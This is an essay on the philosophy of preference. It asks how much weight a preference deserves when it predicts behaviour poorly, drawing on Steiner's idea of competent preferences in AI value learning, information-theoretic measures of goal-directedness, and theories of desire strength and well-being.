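# How much weight a preference deserves when it predicts behaviour poorly

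## What it means for a preference to predict behaviour

A preference ranks one thing above another, such as tea above coffee or a quiet life above a famous one. People attribute preferences to each other to predict behaviour, as when a host guesses what a guest will drink, and to decide on someone's behalf, as doctors, trustees and relatives often must. Usually the same preferences serve both purposes. But a person can care deeply about something that rarely shows in their behaviour, and can act on a trivial taste every time. How much weight to give a preference that matters to someone but predicts almost nothing about them is a question for ethics and the theory of preference. It arises in a clear form in research on artificial intelligence, where a machine has to work out what people want.

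The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and compares one item with another. A value, as used here, is a lasting concern, such as honesty, that lies behind many of a person's preferences. AI researchers often treat the two as the same, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes defining values in terms of preferences as the dominant approach in the field. Observers infer revealed preferences from what a person chooses and stated preferences from what the person says. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Meta-preferences can also concern how others should infer one's preferences and settle conflicts between them.

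Prediction has long been important in the study of preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices and drop all talk of mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far, and philosophers still dispute whether preferences are states of mind or only summaries of what people choose. Don Ross takes a middle position, that revealed preferences are real if they help explain and predict behaviour in a way nothing else in the theory already does. The notion of a competent preference is closely related to this view.

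### Preferences as parts of models

The notion comes from Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts on the Alignment Forum, the second of which is called "Competent Preferences". Steiner writes about value learning, the project of building a machine that infers what people want from their words and actions and then acts on the result. The standard worry about such a machine is Goodhart's law, the principle that when someone optimises hard for a measure, it stops reflecting what they cared about. In Steiner's example, trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they took out of the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it up to deliver it in pieces.

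The trainers in the story obviously wanted a clean pool, but Steiner thinks that this obviousness is misleading. When people apply Goodhart's law to value learning in general, they compare the machine's guess with the person's "True Values", as though a complete ranking of outcomes already existed in the person's head. He doubts that any such ranking exists. To assign one to a person, an observer has to decide which physical system counts as the person, what to do when the person says different things on different days, how to resolve conflicts between inclinations, and how to extend the result to situations the person has never met. Different decisions yield different rankings from the same facts. For example, two observers who agree on every observation of a reluctant addict can still differ over whether to describe the addict as wanting heroin.

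These difficulties show only that values are hard to infer, and there could still be a best answer. When a reader put this to Steiner, he replied that he was mostly arguing against the naive picture, in which humans have a utility function (one numerical scoring of all outcomes) and we can grade the machine against it. The weaker claim is enough for his purpose. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the sequence, he accepts the consequence that several accounts of what someone wants can all be acceptable models of the same person, and that we don't need to treat them as competing guesses at one correct answer.

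On this view a preference is part of a useful model of a person. Steiner compares values to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law is not fundamental, but it works within a limited range of conditions. "She prefers two bananas to one" is a similarly modest regularity, and it can hold without anyone having a full theory of her behaviour. Models of this kind can be better or worse, and Steiner needed a word for that difference.

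### The two banana cases

A preference is competent, in Steiner's sense, when modelling the person as an agent who has it is very useful for prediction. If a man competently prefers two bananas to one, an observer who models him as wanting two can reliably predict his actions across a wide range of contexts, especially those he might expect to meet in real life. He takes two when someone offers them, including on other days and after other conversations.

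In the contrasting case he also says that he prefers two, but people much like him disagree about it. He would have answered differently if he had read the arguments for and against in the opposite order, or if the question had been worded differently. The supposed preference also doesn't help explain his other preferences simply. This is called an incompetent preference, even though he states it sincerely.

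These failings make a preference less useful in different ways. If a preference is sensitive to wording, predictions based on it fail whenever the wording changes. An observer could correct them by learning how each wording sways the person, but the predictions would then depend on knowledge of the wording and no longer on the preference for two bananas. Disagreement with similar people is less obviously a fault, since someone with unusual tastes may act on them consistently. But an observer has to learn an unusual preference separately, because it can't be inferred from what similar people generally want.

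Steiner argues that competence depends on how predictive and efficient the model is, not on how often the person gets what they want. Suppose a machine only ever gives someone one banana at a time. A model could attribute to them the preference "two bananas, except when the machine gives one", which would fit the record better and be impossible to violate. But they can still competently want two, provided that wanting two helps explain how they have reacted to getting one all their life. For example, they might complain, barter for a second, or look longingly at a neighbour's food.

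The reply works only because the observer is predicting more than choices between one banana and two. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a narrower measure, a score for how much better than chance one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given goal. The paper proves that the score is zero for any goal the system cannot affect. If nothing a person does changes how many bananas arrive, their score for wanting more bananas is zero, even if they complain. Yet people plainly have preferences about things they cannot control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of preferring to win a certain lottery prize, and notes that one can find out about such preferences by asking.

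Competence in Steiner's sense is a property of a preference within an observer's model. It differs from decision-making capacity, which lawyers also call competence and which is the legal and medical standard for whether a person may decide a particular matter for themselves. It also doesn't refer to how skilful or sensible anyone is. A patient with full capacity may hold a view about her own treatment that changes with every conversation, while a patient with advanced dementia who lacks the capacity to sign a contract may want the chair by the window so consistently that every nurse on the ward can predict it.

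### Counting in bits

Steiner suggests one possible way to measure competence, which is to subtract the bits of a model's complexity from the bits of its predictive usefulness over some timescale. He gives no figures, so what follows is an illustration.

A bit is a unit of surprise. If an observer gave an event probability *p*, the observer's surprise when it happens is −log₂ *p* bits. An observer who treats each choice between two options as a coin flip gets one bit of surprise per choice, or 100 bits over 100 choices. Suppose the person follows a certain preference in 90 of those choices, and the observer's model gives the preferred option a probability of 0.9 each time. Each of the 90 hits then adds 0.15 bits, for 13.7 in all, and each of the 10 misses adds 3.32 bits, for 33.2 in all. The total is 46.9 bits, so predicting from the preference reduces the observer's surprise by about 53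 bits.

If the person follows the preference in only 55 of the 100 choices, the observer does best by giving the preferred option a probability of 0.55 each time. Encoding the choices then takes 99.3 bits, about 0.7 fewer than without the preference. In general, a preference that someone follows at rate *p* over *n* two-way choices reduces the number of bits needed by *n*(1 − H(*p*)), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the entropy of each choice.

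The next step is to apply a penalty for the complexity that the preference adds to the model. Suppose it takes 10 bits to write the preference into the model, the same number needed to pick one item from a list of 1,024.

| What the observer sees | Bits saved | After a 10-bit charge |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the preference in 90 of 100 choices | 53.1 | +43.1 |
| Follows it in 69 of 100 | 10.7 | +0.7 |
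| Follows it in 55 of 100 | 0.7 | −9.3 |
| Follows it in 770 of 1,400 | 10.1 | +0.1 |
| Faces a single choice and follows it | 1.0 | −9.0 |

Over 100 choices, a preference improves prediction enough to offset this penalty only if the person follows it at least 69 times. The person in the fourth row has the same weak 55 per cent tendency as in the third, but there it just offsets the penalty because the observer has watched about 1,400 choices.

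The subtraction has a Bayesian interpretation. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to judge whether to describe a system as an agent with a goal or as a device that maps inputs to outputs. In the general version of their method, a description that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its initial credibility. The 10-bit subtraction therefore means that the observer starts with odds of about a thousand to one against the preference, and the final score is the logarithm of the odds after seeing the data. A score of +43 puts the odds at roughly nine trillion to one in favour of the model with the preference over the coin flip, while a score of −9.3 puts them at about 620 to one against. The score measures how strong a case the observer has for including the preference in the model, not how strongly the person wants anything.

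The example also overstates how well an observer would do, because it assumes the observer knew in advance that the rate would be 0.9 or 0.55. Orseau and colleagues derive a formula for an observer who starts with every success rate equally likely and learns from the record. Over 100 two-way choices, their formula gives a saving of about 49 bits for the preference followed 90 times. For the one followed 55 times, it gives a loss of about 2 bits before counting complexity, so a tendency that weak is not worth learning from so short a record.

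### A value that comes up once

Suppose a man has to decide, once in his life, whether to report his brother for a crime. Loyalty to his family may settle the matter completely. An observer who knew of this loyalty and predicted his silence with certainty would do only one bit better than a coin flip, because a choice between two options has at most one bit of uncertainty.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a score on their measure can never exceed the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. In their example, a mouse can move towards cheese or away from it. They use natural logarithms, so a mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit, and a mouse that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, or a little over a quarter of a bit. They interpret the score as an amount of evidence, and a problem with few decisions and few options can provide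 only a little.

The cap rises with the number of options, so a single choice among a thousand could save ten bits. The coin flip may also be the wrong comparison. If everyone who knew the man had put the chance of his silence at 1 per cent, a model that predicted it would save 6.6 bits. And a value seldom affects only one act. Loyalty of this kind would probably show in whom he visits and what he worries about at night, and an observer who predicts those things too can save more bits. But this decision alone still saves less than the 10-bit penalty. An observer who has to learn how reliably the man acts on his loyalty does even worse. By the formula of Orseau and colleagues, that observer saves exactly zero bits on one two-way choice, having no grounds beforehand for predicting either option.

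A score near zero can therefore mean either that the person had many occasions to act on the preference and mostly didn't, or that the occasions never came. Dividing the saving by the number of choices helps to tell these apart. The preference followed 55 times in 100 saves 0.007 bits per choice, while the man's loyalty saves a full bit per choice if the observer knew of it beforehand. Steiner's formula uses the total over some timescale, which doesn't show this difference.

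### From a whole model to a single preference

The formula also doesn't score individual preferences. Steiner applies it to a model of a whole person, and says it is tempting to count the preferences in the most economical model of what someone will do as their most competent ones. The natural fix is to subtract the score of the best model without a given preference from the score of the best model with it.

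How much a preference improves a model's score depends on which other preferences the model includes. Imagine a woman who buys her bread at the village shop on 90 days out of 100 and drives to the supermarket on the rest. Either her liking for the shopkeeper or her dislike of driving would predict this. Including one of them saves 53 bits and adds 10 to the model, for a score of 43. Including both still saves 53 bits but adds 20, for a score of 33. So each preference raises the score by 43 if the other is absent and lowers it by 10 if the other is present, although she may well have both. This is the practical effect of Ross's condition that a preference must be useful non-redundantly. The condition is sensible for someone who wants a simple model, but it has an odd result for someone deciding how to treat the woman, because it excludes her affection for the shopkeeper on the ground that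 she also dislikes driving.

Other choices would distinguish her dislike of driving from her liking for the shopkeeper. If the supermarket opened a branch next door to the village shop, only her liking for the shopkeeper would still matter.

### What else the score depends on

That example depends on which contexts the observer includes. Steiner favours those that people might expect to face in real life. This is reasonable for a machine that has to deal with people there, but it makes the score depend partly on a person's circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical ways of behaving can get arbitrarily different scores on their measure if one early difference leads to different surroundings. Two sisters with the same values could differ in the same way if one emigrated at twenty. The score also depends on how easy a preference is to satisfy. In an experiment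 on a small grid, the same researchers widened the target area from one square to four and found that even an agent that behaved perfectly scored lower for pursuing it, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. Similarly, if someone wants only a decent meal in a town full of decent restaurants, their choice of restaurant gives little evidence of that preference.

The time span matters for more than the number of choices it includes, because people change their minds. Orseau and colleagues allow for this by letting the modelled agent switch goals, so the observer can still describe it as an agent as long as the switches are rare. The observer needs only one switch to describe a man who gives up meat at forty, but needs one almost every time for a man whose answer changes with each new phrasing of the question.

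How well a preference predicts behaviour also depends on what the observer is trying to predict. If only choices between goods count, a value that someone professes steadily for decades but seldom acts on predicts almost nothing. If speech counts as behaviour, the same value predicts a great deal, namely what the person will say about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stated preference as either verbal behaviour or a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. A measure of predictive usefulness can count the statement as behaviour and test whether it predicts anything else, but it gives the statement no extra weight for coming from someone with privileged access.

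Finally, the model has to be agent-shaped, meaning that something in it must play the role of preferences. Otherwise the best predictor might be a physical simulation of the body, which would forecast every movement but contain no preferences. Steiner adds that the model should account for human limitations. He takes no actions that would cure cancer, although some such actions are physically possible, and nobody should infer that he prefers cancer to exist. For now he relies on common sense to decide which actions count as available, and in *Goodhart: Endgame* he lists finding agent-shaped models of people among his unsolved problems.

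Predicting a system's behaviour well may not settle what it prefers. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) builds on Daniel Dennett's idea that treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires is a strategy an observer may adopt, and holds that one system can in general be interpreted as an agent in many ways. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise this problem for measures like that of MacDermott and colleagues. A mouse's behaviour in a maze may fit wanting a particular piece of cheese, wanting any cheese, or wanting only to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it models.

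Steiner can accept most of this because he has already given up on a single true description. The objection is more serious when the score has to guide how people are treated. A girl who always takes two bananas may like bananas, or she may be determined not to get less than her brother. If both descriptions fit the record, prediction gives no reason to prefer either, except perhaps that one is shorter. But they differ in what would satisfy her, and very likely in how much she would mind going without.

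### Two claims about importance

Steiner saw that predictive usefulness could not serve every purpose that "True Values" were supposed to serve. Competence, he writes, "is not a substitute for importance". He might hold dearly to a value he is still a bit fuzzy on, yet be fairly rational in exchanges that involve something trivial. The definition concerns how useful a preference is to an observer predicting someone's behaviour, not how that person feels. Steiner does not define importance, and philosophers disagree over whether it lies in how strongly a person feels, in what they would endorse on reflection, or in what is good for them. Predictive usefulness is no substitute for importance on any of these accounts, since none of them depends on an observer.

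By contrast, his second claim is that there is a limit to how much importance "we're willing to attribute" to an incompetent preference. He supports this only by asking how important a preference can really be if it is basically worthless for predicting the person who holds it. As he words it, the limit is on how much importance other people will grant the preference, which might reflect a fact about the person or only the caution of outsiders with little evidence. "Worthless" is also ambiguous. On the bits measure, the man's loyalty to his brother scores nine bits below zero, almost the same as the preference that someone followed on 55 of 100 occasions.

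## What makes a preference important

Steiner comes closest to saying what importance is when he contrasts a preference's usefulness to a predictor with "the feelings of the predictee". Feelings are a natural measure, but people sometimes feel little about what they want most, at least while they are sure of having it. Philosophers have proposed several other measures.

Most of this work is about the strength of desires. A desire has one object, whereas a preference compares two. But someone who wants tea much more than coffee prefers tea, and the gap between those desires is a plausible measure of how much the preference matters to them. Strength is also important in the desire theory of well-being, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Chris Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all supporters of this theory would agree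 that satisfying a stronger desire benefits someone more. Supporters therefore need to explain what makes one desire stronger than another. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* (Burdman 2025) compares the main answers.

### Felt intensity

On the simplest account, the strength of a desire is how intensely a person feels it. This fits hunger, thirst and lust well, since they feel urgent to varying degrees. But in an example Burdman takes from Alfred Mele, a psychiatrist is sexually attracted to a patient and thinks acting on the attraction would be wrong and might damage her career. The attraction may be her most vivid feeling, even though she wants more strongly to do the right thing and keep her career.

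Burdman's other case is his own. There is little he wants more than to see his daughter again, and he would be desperate if he came to believe that he might not. But he is confident that he will, so the desire stays in the background while he writes his paper. The desire is probably as strong when he feels safe as it would be in a crisis, and only his beliefs differ. If it were weaker, he should be willing to give up less for her on a quiet afternoon than in a crisis, which is hard to believe. He also cites a 1998 experiment in which smokers reported stronger cravings when they expected a chance to smoke soon. This result is more ambiguous, because the prospect of a cigarette might have strengthened their desire as well as the craving they felt.

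A revised account is based on how someone would react to getting or losing the thing. This covers the father, who would be distraught to lose his daughter, and explains how a person overjoyed at a promotion can discover that they had wanted it all along. Burdman objects that someone in a depressive spell may still want a friend to do well at work, yet feel no joy at the news of the friend's promotion.

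Felt intensity is probably only loosely related to competence. A craving for a cigarette grows stronger when one is near, so it may help an observer predict the smoker's behaviour over the next ten minutes, but it is much less useful for predicting the next ten years. The revised measure can be even less closely related to competence, because it depends on events that may never happen. An observer watching the father at his desk sees almost no sign of how badly he would take the loss.

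### Judged value and reward

The psychiatrist's case suggests that strength has more to do with judgement. Some philosophers hold that wanting something is partly believing that it is good, and Burdman takes this to suggest that a desire is as strong as the person's commitment to that belief. This seems to be the wrong measure of importance. A man may be certain that a biscuit would be nice and much less certain that reconciling with his sister would be good, even though he thinks a successful reconciliation would be far better than a biscuit. His judgement of how good something would be is a better measure than his certainty that it would be good.

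Even so, wanting something and judging it to be good do not always go together. Infants and animals want things but probably do not judge them to be good. Michael Stocker described how a depressed man who thinks himself worthless may strongly want bad things to happen to him while believing that they are bad. Knowing what a person judges valuable should help predict what they will say, advise and regret. It should also help predict their slow, deliberate choices, but much less their habits and cravings.

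Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder look for the valuation in how people learn instead. On their theory, to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it contributes to the brain's reward signals that drive learning. To want it strongly is to treat it as a large reward. The theory can explain Stocker's man, because his brain can treat as a reward what he consciously judges to be bad. Burdman objects that the theory seems to imply that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire. He adds that someone could accept all of its neuroscience and conclude that desires, as people ordinarily think of them, don't exist. He grants that people may call a desire strong because of its power to shape learning, but denies that this is the only thing they may mean.

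If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, strength in this sense should help an observer predict how behaviour changes, for example which restaurant someone will keep going back to after a few visits. It should help less with a one-off choice, where the person has had no chance to learn.

### Motivational strength

On the most popular account, a desire's strength is its motivational strength, meaning how strongly it inclines someone to act. Mele understands this roughly as a causal power to produce attempts to get what the person desires. Burdman points out that we can't infer this strength from behaviour alone. A powerful desire may never lead to action because a stronger one always overrides it. And if lightning paralysed a man for life, one of his desires would still have been stronger than another when it struck.

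Motivational strength should track a preference's competence at predicting behaviour more closely than any other candidate for what makes a preference important, because both concern what people do. But the match is imperfect. A mother who is equally desperate to attend both of her children's concerts, but can attend only one, may choose unpredictably. Each desire is very strong, but knowing about them doesn't help an observer predict which concert she will attend. Predicting a choice depends on the difference in strength between the competing desires, and on whether the choice ever arises.

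Motivation is a less convincing measure of importance. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, rejects the view that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength. A driver in a rage may feel an overwhelming urge to shout at another motorist and forget about it a minute later. Someone who wants to pay off a credit card before the fines start may forget to, and then the desire doesn't motivate them at all. People with depression can be painfully aware of desires that they can't get themselves to act on. Mariqueo-Russell admits that none of these examples is decisive alone. A defender of the motivational account could say, for instance, that the driver's urge was strong but brief. If so, however, strength is a bad guide to importance, since being able to shout hardly mattered to the driver.

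Many desires also involve no action. A mathematician may want a proposition to be true, and many people want world peace without doing much about it. Mele's account can avoid these cases by covering only desires to do something, but then it gives no measure of other desires, or of the desires of beings that cannot act.

### Persistence and recurrence

Burdman thinks the accounts based on felt intensity and on motivation mainly describe desires at the moment people have them. A pregnant woman who doesn't usually like strawberries may suddenly have an intense craving for them that is hard to resist but reflects nothing lasting about her. A student who wants to graduate, by contrast, still wants to while she is asleep. Burdman calls this a standing desire, a lasting disposition to have desires of a certain kind, and argues that standing desires can be strong in two further ways.

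Persistence and recurrence can both make a preference important. A persistent desire lasts and resists whatever might weaken it. Professional athletes, for example, go on wanting to win despite long training, strict diets and constant pressure. A recurrent desire keeps coming back. Renata, a teenage guitarist in Burdman's example, wants an electric guitar and thinks about it several times a day. She compares models, imagines how people will react when they see her with it and plans how to get the money. Recurrence also helps to explain addiction. Burdman argues that individual cravings aren't always intense and that addicts can usually resist each one, but that the cravings keep returning.

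A desire can look weak or strong depending on the period over which an observer tries to predict behaviour. Suppose a smoker has 30 cravings a day and a 5 per cent chance of giving in to each, independently of the others. The chance that he resists all of them is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, so he has about a 79 per cent chance of smoking at least once. An observer should therefore bet that he will resist any given craving, but also that he will smoke at some point that day.

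A persistent preference is more useful for prediction because the observer doesn't have to keep revising the model, but only if the person has occasions to act on it. A preference that recurs provides occasions, although sometimes only for thought. Burdman imagines someone who badly wants a war to end and is convinced they can do nothing about it. The war keeps entering their thoughts, and news of it catches their attention. Knowing about this desire would help an observer predict what the person reads, but not what they do about the war.

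Burdman concludes that desires can be strong in all these ways and that no kind of strength is privileged in itself. The different kinds may influence one another, and some may be more relevant than others for a particular purpose. He answers the complaint that this leaves the concept of strength unclear by saying that desires may have several dimensions, as many theorists now think emotions do. This is plausible, but it leaves a difficulty for anyone deciding on another person's behalf. An observer who wants to predict behaviour has a practical reason to focus on motivation, but a relative deciding about a patient's care does not. If two of the patient's wishes are strong in different ways, the relative can't settle which should count for more from the facts about strength alone.

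### Wanting something and finding it appealing

Strength may also be the wrong thing to measure if satisfying some strong desires does people no good. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes two senses of wanting. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever they are disposed to try to get, and wants most what they would choose over the alternatives. In the other sense, a person is genuinely attracted to something, which means that it appeals to them and they tend to look forward to it with pleasure or enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction bears on a person's good.

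Heathwood illustrates two senses of "want" with a case from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, a man longs to go for a walk. Then a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and the man visits him with a sinking heart. Afterwards the man says that he didn't want to go at all. Someone might answer that he must have wanted to, since nobody forced him. Heathwood thinks both are right, because they use "want" in different senses.

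The philosopher Warren Quinn described a purer case of behavioural wanting. He imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. Quinn denied that this state would give him any reason to do so. Heathwood adds that if people always have some reason to do what benefits them, turning on radios can't benefit someone in this state either. As Heathwood understands the case, the person acts out of habit, with no emotion or enthusiasm.

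Few real preferences predict behaviour as well as this man's would. An observer needs only a short rule to predict what he will do in any room with a silent radio. If he only presses switches within reach, the observer may do equally well to treat him as a device that responds to silent radios, in the sense of Orseau and colleagues' contrast between agents and devices, and attribute no preference to him. If he also picked locks and borrowed ladders to get to radios, modelling him as wanting them on would be simpler, though he might still find nothing appealing about their being on. The case depends on his not minding silence. If a silent radio made him anxious, turning it on would relieve him, and being able to do so would matter to him.

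Heathwood accepts the same conclusion for an imaginary being that excels at chess and always tries to win, but takes no pleasure in winning and doesn't mind losing. He compares the being to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and holds that winning does the being no good. He suspects that readers who disagree are thinking of someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who seems unemotional but still finds things appealing.

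Another of Heathwood's examples is harder to accept. A smoker who has resolved to quit has intense cravings for a month but doesn't smoke. His resolution is the better predictor of whether he will smoke, although only the cigarettes appeal to him. Heathwood concludes that the month was bad for the smoker, and that if he died at the end of it from something unrelated to smoking, he would have been better off giving in. This seems right about how his life went that month. But he kept his resolution every day, and he might well have said that nothing else that month mattered as much to him. The theory of genuine attraction is only about what is good for a person, which in this case differs from what matters to him.

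### Wishes that are never tested

In an example from Fred Feldman, Lois is in a museum when she hears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and would pay more to avoid this than almost anything else she thinks of that day, but she can't get worked up about it because dinosaurs are extinct. Heathwood compares this day with one that is identical except that she never hears the remark. It would be odd if the remark made her day much better by giving her a strong desire that was certain to be satisfied. Genuine attraction explains why it doesn't, since the thought of not being eaten hardly excites her.

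It would still be terrible for Lois if a dinosaur did eat her. Heathwood explains this by the desperate desires she would have during the attack and all the later satisfactions she would lose. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* explains a similar wish, not to be covered in ants, differently. Such wishes combine a strong aversion to one outcome with a weak attraction to the other. On this view, satisfying an attraction makes a person better off but frustrating it doesn't make them worse off, whereas frustrating an aversion makes them worse off but satisfying it doesn't make them better off.

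The paper illustrates such asymmetries with invented numbers. Compared with not caring either way, one desire adds 5 points to a person's well-being if they satisfy it and subtracts 1 if they don't. Another adds 1 and subtracts 5. Someone deciding which of these desires to give a person should clearly choose the first. But if the person already has both, satisfying either one instead of frustrating it makes a difference of 6 points. This difference corresponds to importance as the word is used here, which is how much it matters that the preference is satisfied. With a preference like Lois's, nearly all of the difference comes from an event that will never happen, so the preference can be very important without showing in her ordinary behaviour.

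### Two objections to genuine attraction

Mariqueo-Russell doubts that the two senses of desire are distinct. Someone may take up a project with enthusiasm, carry on for a while from motivation alone and then become enthusiastic again, apparently with the same desire throughout. Attraction and motivation also both come in degrees. This suggests a single state with two components. Heathwood's paper contains an answer, because he is willing to speak of one desire with two magnitudes, its influence on the will and what Hume called its violence. Either can be zero. On this view, well-being would depend on the desire's violence. The answer seems good enough, and Mariqueo-Russell's own theory also needs to separate how strong a desire is from how much it motivates.

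The objection from anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure, is more serious. People with mild anhedonia may pursue their goals without much excitement, and Mariqueo-Russell finds it implausible that reaching those goals never benefits them in itself. Heathwood could answer that they probably still find their goals somewhat appealing. He describes attraction as a way of relating to its object, and denies that it is a behavioural desire with a feeling added. But on his theory the goals must still count for less as their appeal fades. A father in low spirits may go on saving for his daughter's education, and it is hard to believe that her education matters less to him than it did before. Heathwood's theory could perhaps avoid this result by using Burdman's idea of a standing desire and counting the attraction the father is generally disposed to feel, but the same problem would arise if his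 loss of interest lasted for years.

(Mariqueo-Russell also argues that some people sacrifice themselves with enthusiasm, so that the lack of attraction can't explain every such sacrifice.)

Genuine attraction usually motivates people to some extent, so it should have some connection with competence. But Heathwood acknowledges that choices can vary independently of attraction, which is partly why economists have favoured behavioural preferences. He replies that making welfare easier to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare more likely to be true.

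### Values that fit together

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius starts from values instead of single desires. On her *Books & Papers* page, she argues that people's lives go well to the extent that they succeed in what matters to them emotionally, reflectively and over the long term. According to a review of her book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that a value is appropriate for a person only if it suits their desires and emotions, they endorse it on reflection, and they can fulfil it together with their other values over time. An obsession with money or fame may fail the last condition because it gets in the way of everything else the person cares about.

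This theory explains the smoker better than genuine attraction does. If he values his health, his resolution serves a lasting concern that he endorses, even during a month when the resolution doesn't appeal to him. The radio man's habit isn't tied to any emotion or, presumably, to anything he would endorse. The theory is less clear about people whose feelings and judgements conflict for a long time. The reviewer finds it somewhat ambiguous how such a conflict affects well-being on Tiberius's account. One possibility is that the conflict casts doubt on how far the person holds the value at all.

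Values of this kind should be more competent than most feelings or judgements. Fabian, who combines Tiberius's theory with psychology, quotes her as requiring values to be "emotionally, motivationally, and cognitively suited to a person", so a value that corresponds to nothing in someone's motivation would not qualify. The way these values fit together also helps. Steiner's banana preference was incompetent partly because it didn't help to explain the person's other preferences, whereas a value central to someone's life, such as devotion to their family, helps to explain a great many. But the conditions don't require that the person ever gets to act on a value in a way others can see. A believer in a country that bans her religion might have a value that meets all the conditions and keep it entirely to herself.

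Tiberius has since developed the theory with Jason Raibley. *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*, from the University of Kansas, describes their later version, in which the core of well-being is having personal values and realising them through one's own agency. If that is right, there is a limit to what anyone can do for another person. A daughter can keep her father's garden as he likes it, but if he values gardening itself, she can't do that for him.

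### When what matters to someone is bad

None of these accounts requires that what a person wants be morally good. Suppose a man has longed for years to see a former colleague ruined. He feels this intensely, thinks about it every day, takes every chance to bring it about, and would be delighted if it happened. His wish is competent, and it is important to him by nearly every measure on Burdman's list and by Heathwood's. Tiberius's conditions might exclude the wish if it spoiled the rest of his life, but not merely for being cruel.

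Some desire theorists hope that nobody would want such things if they fully understood them. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood doubts this, since it is hard to see why complete and vivid information would stop everyone from wanting to torture kittens. Alternatively, he says, desire theorists can accept that satisfying a malicious desire can benefit the person who has it, and criticise the desire on moral grounds. They may then have to deny that there is always some reason to do what would benefit someone, or else admit that there is some reason to help the man ruin his colleague.

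The economist John Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice when adding up what is good for society. Heathwood finds it unclear whether Harsanyi thought that satisfying these preferences does nothing for the individual, or only that society shouldn't count the benefit. If satisfying them does nothing for the individual, then a man who wants his colleague ruined loses nothing when others stop him. More plausibly, he loses something he cares about a great deal, and they are right to stop him anyway. In that case his wish is still important to him, but it should have little or no weight in what others decide to do.

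## Cases where prediction and importance come apart

The man who longs to see his colleague ruined cares a great deal about a wish that deserves little weight. Most wishes harm nobody, though, and among these it seems natural to give more weight to the ones that matter more to the person. This is the first premise of a simple argument against weighting preferences by how well they predict behaviour:

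1. Other things being equal, a preference's weight should follow its importance.
2. Some preferences predict behaviour well and matter little.
3. Some preferences predict behaviour poorly and matter a great deal.
4. So predictive success should not set a preference's weight.

The qualification in the first premise allows for malicious wishes and for cases where a preference gets its weight from the person's authority. A solicitor has to carry out a client's instruction to leave a clock to a nephew, even if the client seemed indifferent when giving it. But the premise is hard to deny for someone who is simply trying to do what is good for another person.

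One clear example of either kind would show that a preference's weight doesn't come from how well it predicts behaviour. But people who decide for others can't observe importance directly, and they could still use predictive success to estimate it if the two usually went together. So it also matters how often, and in what circumstances, important preferences predict poorly or unimportant ones predict well.

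### Strong desires that don't move anyone

Mariqueo-Russell rejects "proportionalism", the view that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. If proportionalism were true, an observer who knew a person's beliefs and options could work out from their actions what they most wanted overall, and the third premise would be hard to defend.

Severe depression is probably the best evidence against proportionalism. Mariqueo-Russell takes a case from the philosopher Steven Swartzer about a man whose son was getting married. The man knew that emotional events triggered his depression, so he had electroshock therapy beforehand, although he had always hated the idea of it. The therapy didn't help, and on the day of the wedding he couldn't get out of bed. He said it broke his heart. Mariqueo-Russell thinks it would be perverse to insist that he didn't really want to go.

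The philosopher Ian Tully argues that severe depression weakens or removes desires, since people who neither pursue something nor enjoy getting it probably don't want it. Mariqueo-Russell accepts that this sometimes happens. But if the father had stopped wanting to go to the wedding, it is hard to see why he had the therapy or was heartbroken to miss the day.

A better objection is that he wanted to go but dreaded it even more, in which case his desires did motivate him in proportion to their strength. Mariqueo-Russell replies that depressed people who can't get out of bed tend to report a lack of motivation rather than an aversion to getting up. But this man expected the wedding to upset him, so dread seems quite a plausible explanation in his case. Even so, that explanation would defend proportionalism without showing that important preferences predict behaviour well. Anyone who predicted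 from his wish that he would attend was wrong, whether dread outweighed the wish or depression stopped it from motivating him.

The wish did help to predict that he would have the therapy. An observer who didn't know about it would have been very surprised that he chose to undergo a treatment he hated. So a preference can completely fail to predict the act it is about and still predict what the person does to prepare for that act.

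Mariqueo-Russell's other main evidence is self-sacrifice. Mark Overvold argued that desire theories of well-being make self-sacrifice impossible, because if people always act on their strongest balance of desires, and doing so is always best for them, then no informed and voluntary act can be a sacrifice. But in Overvold's example, a father who kills himself so that his life insurance will pay for his children's education does seem to sacrifice himself. Heathwood answers that the father loses all the satisfactions he would have had later. That doesn't explain smaller sacrifices, such as spending a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution while wishing to be in the park. Mariqueo-Russell's explanation is that the desire to hand out leaflets is weaker than the desire to be in the park, but motivates out of proportion to its strength.

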